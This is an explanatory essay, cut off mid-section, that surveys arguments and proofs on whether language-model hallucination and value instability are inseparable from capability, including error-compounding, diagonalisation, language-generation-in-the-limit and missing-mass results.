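# Are hallucination and value instability separable from language model capability?

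## What the claim says and how it could be tested

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. These models run chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, and they sometimes hallucinate, which means they present plausible false statements as fact. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating* describes a 2023 case in which a federal judge fined a New York law firm $5,000 after a lawyer used ChatGPT to draft a brief that cited more than six invented court cases. Models also show value instability, which means the values they state or act on change without good reason. Some researchers and commentators trace both faults to the same properties that make models capable. Capability here means how well a model does tasks, including how many facts it can correctly supply. If they are right, developers cannot remove the faults without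 making models less capable.

### Where the claim comes from

The best-known statement of the claim is a post of 9 December 2023 by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher then at OpenAI. Its opening, which Willison (2023) quoted on his weblog, says that "in some sense, hallucination is all LLMs do" (LLMs are large language models). Karpathy writes that a prompt starts a kind of dream, which usually goes somewhere useful, and that people call it hallucination only when it goes somewhere false. Walker reprints the full post in *Rudy Rucker and John Walker on Artificial Intelligence in the Roaring Twenties*. It goes on to contrast LLMs with search engines, which return stored documents word for word and so never dream or produce anything new. Karpathy then separates the bare model from the assistant that a company builds around it. The assistant does have a hallucination problem, he writes, "and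 we should fix it", and he lists ways to do so, including retrieving documents, comparing several sampled answers and using tools. People who cite the opening as proof that nobody can fix hallucination leave out this part of the post.

Yann LeCun, then at Meta, made a harder argument. Language models are autoregressive: they produce one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each conditioned on the tokens before it. In lecture slides, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, supposes that each token has a probability *e* of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

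P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ,

which shrinks exponentially as *n* grows. With *e* at 1%, the chance of a fully correct answer halves about every 70 tokens, and at 0.1% about every 700. The slide calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The algebra is right, but its assumptions are disputed. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three: the error probability is the same at every token, errors are independent of one another, and the model never recovers from one. LeCun has acknowledged that independence is a strong assumption. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes a version of his slide that includes the words "assuming independence of errors", and Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that he called the assumption strong in a 2024 interview. Miranda's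 alternative is a process with two states, on track and off track, in which the model has some chance of recovering at each step. If a model leaves the track with probability 1% per token and returns with probability 10%, its chance of being on track settles at about 91%, however long the text runs. The original formula alone therefore cannot show that long answers must fail. Miranda proposes fitting both the original formula and the two-state process to real systems but does not yet report the result.

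LeCun still holds the same conclusion but has changed some of his reasons. He regards the language-model approach as essentially a dead end, according to Brown University (2026). In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he argues mainly that training can't cover every question. Developers can train a model on common questions, but the supply of possible questions is infinite, and somewhere in the long tail the model produces nonsense. He also says that systems that generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best are "no longer pure LLMs". Under that definition, nothing these combined systems achieve can count against the claim, but the claim is also less relevant to the products people use.

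In *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will...* (O'Brien, 2023), Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, said of hallucination, "This isn't fixable", and blamed a mismatch between the technology and its proposed uses. In the same article, Sam Altman of OpenAI expected large improvements but spoke of a balance between creativity and perfect accuracy. In February 2023, Willison (2023) had recorded a remark about Microsoft's Bing chatbot that one can clamp down on hallucinations, "and it is super-boring", because the answer is then "I don't know" all the time. More recently, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) described hallucination as an intrinsic property of probabilistic language models rather than a passing engineering problem.

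The main reply, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech in September 2025, was *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which argues that hallucinations are inevitable only for models at an early stage of training. OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), says they are not inevitable at all, because a model can decline to answer. Within two weeks, a Computerworld headline, cited in Illinois Tech's *Hallucinations are inherent to AI*, said that OpenAI "admits" hallucinations are mathematically inevitable. The paper could be read in such opposite ways because it contains a proof about one stage of training and an argument about another.

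### How developers train a model

In the first stage, pretraining, developers train a network to predict the next token in a very large body of text. As OpenAI's announcement points out, the statements in that text are not labeled true or false. The network learns to approximate the distribution of fluent language, and it picks up grammar, facts and styles of argument because they help prediction. The result is a base model. Given the start of an obituary, it continues in the usual form and gives a date of birth, whether or not the training text contained the right one.

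Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers may show the model good answers written by experts, or have people rate many of its outputs and then adjust it to make highly rated outputs more likely. LeCun explains to Manyika that when the output is a program or a mathematical proof, a machine can run or check it, so no human rating is necessary. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), describes training against such automatic checks as the new major stage of 2025 and says it led models to develop strategies that look like reasoning.

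Many statements of the claim describe only pretraining. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told O'Brien in 2023 that models are "just sort of designed to predict the next word" and so will sometimes do it inaccurately. This fairly describes a base model, but post-training can reward other behaviour, including saying "I don't know", so a fault that pretraining makes unavoidable may not remain in the finished product.

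### Counting right and wrong answers

OpenAI's announcement compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly (its accuracy) and 75% wrongly (its error rate), and declined to answer 1% (its abstention rate). The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. A ranking by accuracy alone puts o4-mini ahead, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. OpenAI treats the error rate here as the rate of hallucination, which is slightly too broad if a model warned the reader that some of its wrong answers were guesses.

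A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose gpt-5-thinking-mini had marked 20 of its 48 answers as 80% certain and the other 28 as 20% certain. It would be well calibrated if about 16 of the 20 and about 6 of the 28 were right, which add up to its 22 correct answers. It would be just as well calibrated if it had marked all 48 as 46% certain, but then its confidence would not help separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Separating them is a different ability, called discrimination, and it determines how much a model loses by abstaining.

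### The argument and its three versions

The argument has two premises. The first is that one mechanism, generating likely text that goes beyond anything stored, produces both the ability and the fault. The second is that removing the fault would mean removing that mechanism. If both are true, a model cannot keep the ability without also keeping the fault.

The newest evidence for the first premise comes from *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (Glazer, Orgad and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers studied two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and neutralised their internal components one at a time by replacing each component's output with its average. They selected the ten components whose neutralisation most reduced the models' scores for creative story-writing, then repeated the interventions while the models answered factual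 questions. Neutralising several of the ten raised the share of correct answers by amounts well outside the range produced by 200 randomly chosen components. They also found that pushing a model's internal state towards creative writing lowered its factual accuracy, while pushing it the other way raised it.

This supports a shared mechanism, at least for storytelling in two models far smaller than the leading ones. It gives much less support to the second premise, because a shared mechanism can be restrained without being removed. The intervention removed some of the errors, and the models still worked and got more facts right than before. They lost inventiveness in fiction, but a developer could in principle apply the intervention to factual questions and turn it off for stories.

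An earlier experiment also counts against the idea that invention and truth trade off at a fixed rate. In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) applied three known methods of reducing hallucination to models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), then measured the variety and novelty of the programs and stories the models wrote. They had expected all three methods to reduce creativity. A method that makes the model draft an answer, write questions to check it and then revise mostly raised the scores, by roughly 5–8% on stories for two of the three models tested. A method that subtracts the predictions of the network's early layers from those of its later ones lowered them, by about 8% in the worst case. Retrieving documents, which they tried only on programming, made no consistent difference.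 Both benchmarks measure creativity, not factual error, so the results do not show how much hallucination each method removed. They do suggest that any loss of creativity depends on the method used.

People who accept some form of the argument also mean different things by it, and evidence that refutes one version may not affect another. The strict version claims that every capable model must have the fault. A single capable model without the fault would refute it. Examples of faulty models can't establish it, however many there are, because the next model might be different. That would take a proof, so its defenders turn to mathematics.

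The training claim is weaker: the usual way of training capable models produces the fault, though another way might not. A capable model without the fault would refute this claim if it had been trained in the usual way, whereas one trained in an unusual way would refute only the strict claim. Kalai and colleagues defend a training claim, since they blame the objective of pretraining and the habit of scoring models in ways that reward guessing. LeCun's slide is closer to the training claim than its tone suggests, because he allows for a redesign.

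The trade-off claim is that developers can reduce the fault only by giving up some capability. Altman's point about balance and the complaint about a boring Bing are both examples. A change that reduced the fault without weakening any other ability would refute it.

### Two easy cases

A model that replies "I don't know" to all 100 questions has 0% accuracy, a 0% error rate and 100% abstention. It never hallucinates, but it is useless, so it does not refute the claim. A low error rate therefore has to be judged together with what the model can still answer.

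Kalai and colleagues offer a better case. They describe a system that looks up answers in a database of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, uses a calculator for well-formed sums such as 3 + 8, and says "I don't know" to everything else. If the database covers 30 of the 100 questions, the system scores 30% accuracy with no errors, which on SimpleQA would beat both OpenAI models. This refutes any version of the strict claim in which "capable" means only "gives useful answers". A defender can reasonably reply that capability in the interesting sense includes things a lookup table cannot do, such as summarising a contract or coping with a question in unfamiliar words. But the defender must then say how broad a model has to be before the fault becomes unavoidable.

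The lookup table avoids error because it can check exactly whether a question is in its database. A language model has no list of the facts it contains. These facts are spread across billions of parameters, mixed in with the patterns that let it produce a likely answer when it has no fact. The central question in the dispute over hallucination is whether training can give it a good enough substitute for such a list.

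### The cost claim as a curve

The claimed trade-off between avoiding errors and accuracy is easiest to judge on a graph with error rate on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. The model that always says "I don't know" is at the origin, and the lookup table is at zero errors and 30% accuracy. An ordinary model that answers only when its confidence passes a threshold traces a curve as that threshold changes. At a threshold of zero, it answers every question, so its accuracy and error rate add up to 100%. As the threshold rises, it drops wrong answers and, unless its confidence separates right from wrong perfectly, some right ones too, until it answers nothing and reaches the origin.

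Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated one such curve for a well-calibrated model that is wrong a quarter of the time. To cut its error rate from 25% to 5%, the model must withhold 52% of its correct answers. Out of 100 questions, it goes from 75 right and 25 wrong to about 36 right, 5 wrong and 59 declined. The researchers call this loss a "utility tax" and conjecture that some loss of this kind is unavoidable, because models may be unable to separate their true answers from their false ones perfectly.

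Raising the threshold moves a model along its curve. Developers can also shift the curve, so that the model gets more right at the same error rate, by teaching it more facts or improving its ability to tell which answers to trust. Yona and colleagues complain that many announcements of reduced hallucination describe a move along the curve as though it were a shift. The claim that caution sacrifices correct answers therefore has two versions. It is close to a truism that a given model gives fewer correct answers when it is more cautious. The version worth testing is the substantial prediction that no training can shift the curve far enough to make that loss negligible.

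The two OpenAI models show how hard it is to distinguish the cases with only one point per model. Between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, errors fell by 49 per 100 questions and correct answers by only 2. If o4-mini had declined questions at random until its errors fell to 26, it would have kept about 8 of its 24 correct answers. The newer model kept 22, so random refusal doesn't explain the difference. The curve might have shifted, or o4-mini might already have had a good confidence signal that its training didn't reward it for using. Finding out would require the whole curve for each model, which Yona and colleagues ask researchers to publish. It would also require tests on other tasks, since a model that learns to refuse obscure questions may become evasive about easy ones or less helpful with code.

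They also propose that, instead of choosing between answering and abstaining, a model can give its best guess and say that it is a guess. If a hallucination is a falsehood presented as fact, then a wrong answer with an honest warning is an error but not a hallucination, and the reader still benefits from the guesses that are right. The remark about Bing ended with the same idea, that the chatbot "shouldn't sound so confident" in such cases. This makes it harder to argue that reducing hallucination means losing useful answers than to argue the same about error in general, provided that the warnings follow the model's actual uncertainty. If every sentence is hedged equally, the reader can't use the warnings to judge which answers are more likely to be wrong.

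### Why the two faults need separate answers

LeCun argues in his 2024 slides that autoregressive models "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc." and are not controllable, so his claim covers both hallucination and value instability. His compounding formula applies to behaviour only if bad behaviour counts as a departure from the set of correct answers, and then the same doubts about independence and recovery apply. He gives a different reason for behaviour, which is that models mimic their training data. Imitation could make a model's values shift depending on whom it is talking to, even if it made no factual errors.

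Hallucination and value instability are also measured differently. A birthday can be checked on its own, but testing for value instability requires comparing a model's responses with one another and deciding which changes of circumstance should affect them. A model can pass such a test by being consistently bad. Abstaining is the simplest way to avoid hallucination, but it works less well for value instability because declining to help someone in difficulty already expresses a value.

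## Impossibility proofs for unlimited questions and languages

Researchers have taken two approaches to proving the strict claim, that every capable model must hallucinate. One applies computability theory, the study of which problems computer programs can solve, to a hypothetical model that must answer every possible question. The other applies the theory of language learning to a hypothetical model that must produce new sentences of a language it has learned only from examples. How much either approach proves about a real chatbot depends mostly on the definitions it uses.

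### A truth that contradicts every model

Truth in the real world is hard to define formally, so Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, define it for what they call a formal world. This consists of every possible question (any finite string of text) and a function *f*, the ground truth, that gives each question exactly one correct answer. The function has to be computable, which means that some program can work out the answer to any question in a finite time. A language model is also a computable function from questions to answers, and its answers change as it trains on more examples. Write *h*⁽ⁱ⁾(*s*) for the model's answer to question *s* after *i* training examples. The model hallucinates with respect to *f* if

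for every *i* there is some question *s* such that *h*⁽ⁱ⁾(*s*) ≠ *f*(*s*).

A model escapes only by reaching, after some finite amount of training, a state in which it answers every possible question correctly.

The proof uses diagonalisation, a technique that Georg Cantor introduced in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Take any class of models that a program could list one after another. All existing language models belong to such a class, because their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. Count each training stage of a model as a separate entry, so that the list runs *h*₀, *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on. List the questions as *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on. Then write every model's answer to every question in a table. Here is one corner of such a table, with invented answers that are all numbers:

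| | *s*₀ | *s*₁ | *s*₂ | *s*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model *h*₀ | **4** | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Model *h*₁ | 4 | **1** | 2 | 0 |
| Model *h*₂ | 5 | 7 | **3** | 9 |
| Model *h*₃ | 4 | 1 | 2 | **6** |
| Truth, version A | 5 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Truth, version B | 5 | 8 | 4 | 10 |

Version A of the truth adds 1 to each bold entry on the diagonal. Model *h*₀ is therefore wrong about *s*₀, model *h*₁ is wrong about *s*₁, and so on. Model *h*₂ is right about *s*₀ but wrong about *s*₂. Every model in the class has a row, so every model gets at least one question wrong. The truth is also computable, because a program can answer question number *i* by running model number *i* on it and adding 1 to the result.

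Xu and his co-authors then strengthen the result from one error per model to infinitely many. In version B, the correct answer to each question differs from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list. In the table, it is the largest of those answers plus 1. Model *h*₀ is then wrong about every question, *h*₁ about every question from *s*₁ onwards, and *h*₃ about every question from *s*₃ onwards.

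A third theorem covers all computable models. No program can list all of them, so the theorem shows that each model hallucinates on some ground truth, but not that they all hallucinate on the same one. A model therefore cannot eliminate its hallucinations by checking its own reasoning, because a model together with its checks is another computable function.

Each proof starts with the models and then constructs a truth that contradicts them. The theorems therefore prove that every model errs in some possible world, but not that ours is such a world. Xu and colleagues reply that the formal world is part of the real one, and they name real problems that are too hard for whole classes of models. One is listing all strings of a given length, which takes exponentially more time as the length grows. They tested five models from 2023 and 2024 on this task. With the letters *a* and *b*, Llama 2 managed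 strings of length 2 and failed at 3, and two versions of GPT-4 managed length 6 and failed at 7. But there are only 128 strings of length 7, which fit easily into the space these models had for an answer, and a simple program prints them instantly, so the failure reflects a weakness of those models and is not an example of the theorem.

An appendix to the same paper shows that if the truth belongs to a family of functions that a program can list, some learner will be free of errors after finitely many examples. The learner can go through the list and adopt the first function that fits every example it has seen. Hallucination is inevitable, in this sense, only when a single model has to work for every computable truth.

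### Extending the argument to each stage of a model

Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024) argue in *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This* that training data, fact retrieval, interpretation of the user's intent and text generation each carry a nonzero probability of hallucination that no improvement can remove.

The argument that training data is always incomplete uses a model that outputs the sentence "there exist true facts beyond the facts in my training database" (slightly shortened). If the sentence is false, the model has produced a falsehood. If it is true, nothing in the data can verify it, and the argument's definition of hallucination includes unverifiable statements. Few people would accept this definition, because it counts a true statement as a hallucination.

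For the other stages they rely on problems that no program can solve in general. The best known is the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. They infer that a language model cannot know in advance what it will generate, and so might generate anything. The inference fails because Turing's result only rules out a single method that works for all programs, and the behaviour of a particular program can still be easy to predict. Developers also cap the length of a model's answers, so a deployed model always stops. And a probability above zero could still be one in a trillion. They are right that no dataset contains every fact, so any model will meet questions it cannot answer from what it has learned, but it doesn't follow that the model must make something up.

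### What the definitions count as an error

Xu and his co-authors define a hallucination as any mismatch with the ground truth, so a wrong answer to an intractable logic puzzle counts just as an invented court case does. They acknowledge that their theorems do not account for hallucinations about problems within a model's computational reach. Giving someone's date of birth is such a problem, since it takes one remembered fact and almost no computation. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) add in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that the definition makes impossibility much easier to prove. If a model is given the start of a sequence of 0s and 1s that could continue either way, it cannot determine the next digit, yet a wrong guess counts as a hallucination.

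Abstaining doesn't avoid hallucination under this definition either, because "I don't know" is not the correct answer. In their discussion, however, Xu and his co-authors allow a model to decline any number of questions, and they accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. But if a model answers any question outside its training data, they can construct a world in which that answer is wrong. The calculator in Kalai and colleagues' lookup-table example answers 3 + 8 without having stored the sum, so it too hallucinates in a formal world where 3 + 8 is not 11, though this is no reason to distrust it.

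In *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) adapt the diagonal argument to models that choose their answers partly at random, as real models do. For each model, they pick a question and count every answer as correct except the model's most probable one. With *N* possible answers, that one has a probability of at least 1/*N*, so the model is wrong at least that often. This guarantee is very weak, because with a million possible answers the minimum error rate is only one in a million, even on a question chosen to make the model fail.

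They also prove that a model can avoid hallucinating if it can consult an oracle, an outside source that is always right, because it can copy the oracle's answer. Xu and his co-authors likewise accept that their third theorem does not apply to a model with access to an outside source of knowledge. Search engines and databases are not perfect oracles, though. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, a system that retrieved documents reached about 98.6% accuracy but scored 76.5% on a robustness test with 15% noise in the data.

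### Infinitely many errors can be very rare

The diagonal argument proves that a model makes infinitely many errors, but it doesn't establish how often users would encounter them. Suppose users ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong about every question after question 20 is wrong about infinitely many questions, but users encounter its errors only about once in a million attempts. Kalai and Vempala's bound, by contrast, sets a minimum rate of hallucination under certain conditions.

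Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, turn this point into a theorem. They allow each question to have a set of acceptable answers, *F*(*s*), and define the hallucination probability of a model *h* as

HP(*h*) = Pr[*h*(*S*) is not in *F*(*S*)],

where *S* is a question drawn at random from those that people ask. They first prove a stronger version of the negative result, in which a single truth makes every possible language model err on infinitely many questions. Then they prove that a suitable training method can push the hallucination probability as close to zero as desired, with as high a probability of success as desired, whatever the truth is. Both theorems hold together because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability.

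The positive theorem requires that the training questions come independently from the same distribution as users' later questions, that the training answers all be acceptable, and that there be enough data. Suzuki and his co-authors say the second condition could be loosened so that only the most frequent answer to each question has to be acceptable. To know in advance how much data is enough, developers need some information about how long the questions tend to be, but no knowledge of grammar or meaning.

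The proof requires an enormous amount of data because its method is a "rote memorizer", which stores every question and answer in its training data and returns a blank for anything else. It succeeds once that data covers nearly every question people are likely to ask. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of just 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues also show that, without further assumptions, no cleverer method can do much better in the worst case. They offer the theorem as a rebuttal and do not recommend the method. They conclude that if hallucinations are a problem in a real system, the cause lies in its data or its algorithm, and the diagonal argument does not explain it. That conclusion seems right, but it leaves open whether a practical amount of data would be enough.

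The condition that training and use share one distribution is also hard to meet. Users ask about events that happened after training, and some deliberately seek out unusual questions. Errors that were negligibly rare may become common as the questions change.

### The open-world argument

In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025), Bowen Xu of Temple University rejects the diagonal proof but shares its conclusion. He points out that real inputs and outputs have a maximum length, so the number of possible questions is finite and a large enough training set could in theory contain them all. He also thinks that "I don't know" should not simply count as a wrong answer. He agrees with Suzuki and his co-authors that hallucination can become rare in a closed world, where future cases resemble past ones. But he argues that an intelligent system has to work in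 an open world, where the range of tasks has no limit and the future may differ from the past.

He distinguishes three sources of error. First, the world may change, as when China's capital is no longer Chang'an, but he regards the resulting error as outdated knowledge rather than hallucination. Second, a model may contradict its training data, which developers can in principle correct because the data is finite. Third, a model may generalise wrongly to a case it has never seen. He considers this unavoidable, because past experience can support several generalisations and cannot guarantee any of them. A second model trained to detect errors would not solve the problem, because it would have to generalise too.

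He also argues that abstention is not a complete solution, because a model that declined to answer everything it had not memorised would be little better than a database. For example, a system that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that *x* × 2 = *x* + *x* should be able to answer 1 × 2, even if that question is not in its records.

This is an old argument about induction, which Bowen Xu traces to David Hume. It shows that no learner, human or language model, can be certain of always being right, but it does not show that a learner has to present its uncertain generalisations as fact. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain is generalising to an unseen day without asserting anything false. The arithmetic example is also weaker than it looks. The answer to 1 × 2 follows by logic from what the system has learned, so a cautious system could give it safely and still decline questions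 that require a guess. The argument leaves open the harder question of how much useful work falls between secure deduction and guessing, and whether a model can tell where a given answer falls.

### Generating sentences of an unknown language

The other family of proofs begins with a game from Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), *Language Generation in the Limit*, where a language is any infinite set of strings. An adversary secretly picks a language *K* from a list that both players know and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string in *K* eventually appears. After each one, the learner must produce a string in *K* that has not appeared yet. It gets no feedback on whether it succeeded. The learner wins if, from some point on, all its outputs are valid. An output outside *K* corresponds to a hallucination.

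A toy family of languages, with whole numbers in place of sentences, illustrates this. For each whole number *a*, positive or negative, the family has a language "from *a* upward", which contains *a*, *a* + 1, *a* + 2 and so on. It also has one language that contains all whole numbers.

In 1967 Mark Gold studied a harder version of the game, in which the learner must name the language. The adversary can always prevent this in the toy family. It starts by revealing 0, 1, 2 and so on. The learner must eventually guess "from 0 upward", because that would be correct if the adversary continued this way forever. The adversary then reveals −1 and continues upward from where it had stopped. Once the learner guesses "from −1 upward", the adversary reveals −2, and so on. In the end every whole number appears, so the secret language was the one with all of them, and the learner never settled on it.

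Generating is much easier than identifying *K*, because the learner can add 1 to the largest number so far and the result is valid in every language of the family. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a learner can win the generation game for any list of languages that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, however complicated the languages are, even when *K* is impossible to identify.

*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) summarises how their algorithm works. At each step it builds a chain of candidate languages, each of which contains all the strings revealed so far and is a subset of the candidates before it. The algorithm then outputs a new string from the last candidate it is allowed to consider at that step. After enough steps, *K* itself is in the chain and every later candidate is a subset of *K*. The outputs are then valid, but they may come from an ever narrower part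 of *K*. The algorithm makes mistakes early on because it generates too broadly, and it later avoids them by generating more narrowly.

This theorem counts against the strict claim. Even when an adversary chooses the examples, a generator can eventually stop producing invalid strings while continuing to produce new ones. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas also studied examples drawn at random from *K*, and found that the probability of error can fall exponentially as the number of examples grows.

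### The conflict between validity and breadth

Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether a generator could avoid invalid strings without narrowing its range. In the toy family, three simple generators show the difficulty:

| What the generator may produce | If *K* is "from −5 upward" | If *K* is all whole numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Only the number after the largest seen | Valid, but very narrow | Valid, but very narrow |
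| Any unseen number above the smallest seen | Valid, and complete once −5 has appeared | Valid, but misses everything below the smallest seen |
| Any unseen whole number | Invalid, since it includes −6 | Valid and complete |

Kalavasis and colleagues define breadth in terms of a generator's support, which is the set of strings it has any chance of producing. Let *G*ₙ be the generator after training on a set *S*ₙ of *n* random examples. It achieves breadth if

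Pr[support of *G*ₙ contains every string of *K* outside *S*ₙ] → 1 as *n* grows.

A generator is valid, or "consistent" in their terms, if the probability that its support contains anything other than unseen strings of *K* goes to 0. A generator with both properties would eventually be able to produce all the unseen strings of *K* and nothing else.

They prove that no generator of a very general type can have both properties for a list of languages that cannot be identified in Gold's game. In the toy family, a generator with both properties would allow an observer to identify the language, which is impossible for this family. The observer could test whether −1, −2, −3 and so on were among the generator's possible outputs or the examples already seen, going further down at each step. If the numbers stopped at −5, the observer would conclude that *K* was "from −5 upward", and if they never stopped,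 that *K* was all whole numbers.

The argument requires a way to check whether a generator could output a given string. Kalavasis and his co-authors show that this is always possible for generators that produce one token at a time, including language models that can call a code interpreter. Moses Charikar and Chirag Pabbaraju, in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), then found a list of languages for which no generator of any type succeeds. The two groups later independently extended this result to a broad class of lists.

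The conflict still depends on which languages are on the list. Without the language of all whole numbers, the toy family would have no conflict, because the second generator in the table would eventually become both valid and complete. Many richer families have the conflict, including the regular languages, the simplest standard class in computer science.

Both definitions are all-or-nothing. A generator fails on validity if it has any chance of producing an invalid string, and on breadth if there is some valid string it can never produce. An ordinary language model gives every possible next token some probability, so it fails on validity no matter what it has learned, unless developers exclude unlikely tokens. Users wouldn't notice either failure if it affected only one string in a trillion.

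### Weaker forms of breadth and the effect of wrong examples

The conflict persists under slightly weaker definitions. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas studied "approximate breadth", which lets a generator miss any finite number of valid strings but still forbids invalid ones. They also studied a version that permits both omissions and hallucinations, provided that the generator's output stays closer to *K* than to any other language on the list. For lists that don't allow identification, token-by-token generators whose range of outputs eventually stops changing can achieve neither.

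A larger relaxation does help. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), whose result the Yale researchers report in a later version of their paper, require only that the generator cover a reasonable share of the language. They designed an algorithm that eventually stops producing invalid strings and still covers a substantial fraction of *K*. The second generator in the table illustrates this. If *K* is all whole numbers, it misses infinitely many of them but can still produce about half, counting outward from zero. Some experimental evidence also supports a compromise. Allen-Zhu and Li, whom Kalavasis and his co-authors cite, trained small GPT models on artificial grammars and found that the models could achieve good, though imperfect, validity and variety together.

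The result reverses if the learner also sees strings from outside *K*, labelled as such. Gold showed that the learner can then identify any language in a numbered list by always guessing the first one that fits all the labels so far. In the toy family, learning that −6 is not in *K* rules out the language of all whole numbers. A learner that has identified *K* can generate from it with full breadth and no invalid strings.

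Kalavasis and colleagues see this as theoretical support for post-training with human feedback. The comparison is encouraging but loose. Gold's learner eventually receives a correct label for every possible string, while human raters label only a tiny share of what a model could write and sometimes make mistakes.

Examples of errors also matter for detecting hallucinations after a model produces them. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that detecting hallucinations from correct examples alone is as hard as identifying the language, so a separate checker trained only on true statements would face the same obstacle as the generator.

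### Which version of the claim each proof reaches

The diagonal proof establishes the strict claim only if we define a capable model as one that must handle every computable truth and count every wrong or missing answer as a hallucination. Few people use either definition when they complain about a chatbot. Because the proof holds for any training method, it doesn't support the training claim, which is that the usual method in particular is responsible. It also has no bearing on the cost claim, since it doesn't compare what a model loses with what it gains. The proof by Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla is meant to establish the strict claim but doesn't. The open-world argument shows that every learner is fallible, but not that every learner must state falsehoods as fact.

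The results on language generation are closer to how developers build models. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem contradicts the strict claim in their setting, provided that capability does not require full breadth. If it does, the theorem of Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas supports a form of the cost claim, because a generator that learns only from valid examples must lose some breadth to eliminate invalid output. The theorem sets no minimum on how much useful breadth the generator must lose. It also supports a limited form of the training claim, because the obstacle disappears when the training data include enough labelled errors, which pretraining on unlabelled text does not provide.

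## Why models trained to predict text invent rare facts

Unlike the proofs about unlimited questions, a statistical argument gives a minimum rate of hallucination. It applies only to base models and mainly to arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern that a model could learn. Birthdays are the standard example. Memorising a thousand of them doesn't help with the next person's, whereas someone who has learned to spell a thousand words can often spell a new one.

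Kalai and Vempala (2023) first proved, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, that a base model that predicts text well must state some false arbitrary facts, whatever its network design and even if every sentence in its training data is true. It must do so at a rate close to the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, which later work calls the singleton rate.

### What facts seen once reveal about facts never seen

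The link between the two comes from a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose someone collects 100 birthday notices at random, and 20 of them are about people who appear only once in the collection. Turing's method estimates a 20% chance that the next notice will be about someone not yet in the collection.

The reason is that a notice taken out of the pile concerns someone absent from the other 99 exactly when that person appears only once in the pile. This is true of 20 of the 100 notices, so the 101st should have about a 20% chance of concerning someone new. Statisticians call the probability of meeting something unseen the "missing mass". The estimate is accurate in large samples. With a million examples, a bound that Kalai and colleagues cite puts it within about 0.6 percentage points of the truth with 99% probability.

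A base model imitates its training text, so roughly 20% of the birthday sentences it writes should be about people who do not appear in that text. It has no information about their birthdays, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong for each person, so almost 20% of its birthday sentences will be false.

The guaranteed errors are on facts that never appeared in the training data. Facts that appeared once are used only to measure how many of these errors there are, so a model could memorise every one of them and still err at this rate. The singleton rate also counts examples rather than distinct facts. If 80 of the 100 notices were about Albert Einstein and the other 20 were about 20 different people, the rate would still be 20%, although 20 of the 21 people appeared only once.

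Kalai and Vempala's theorem applies to calibrated models, where calibration concerns the probabilities a model gives to pieces of text, not the confidence it expresses in an answer. A model is calibrated if, for every set of statements to which it gives the same probability, that probability equals their average frequency in real text. The theorem's lower bound on the hallucination rate is the singleton rate, minus the model's miscalibration, minus some terms that are small for realistic amounts of data.

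### Generating true sentences and recognising them

In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues extended the argument to other kinds of error. They show that, for a calibrated model, generating valid text is at least as hard as recognising it. They call the recognition task Is-It-Valid. Half of its examples are valid texts, which appear in proportion to their frequency in real text, and half are errors picked evenly from all plausible errors. Any language model can do this task if we label a text "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible errors. The central result is

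err ≥ 2·errᵢᵢᵥ − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

- err is the probability that a text the model generates is an error.
- errᵢᵢᵥ is the share of Is-It-Valid examples that the model labels wrongly.
- |*V*| is the number of plausible texts that are valid. For birthdays, |*V*|/|*E*| is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.
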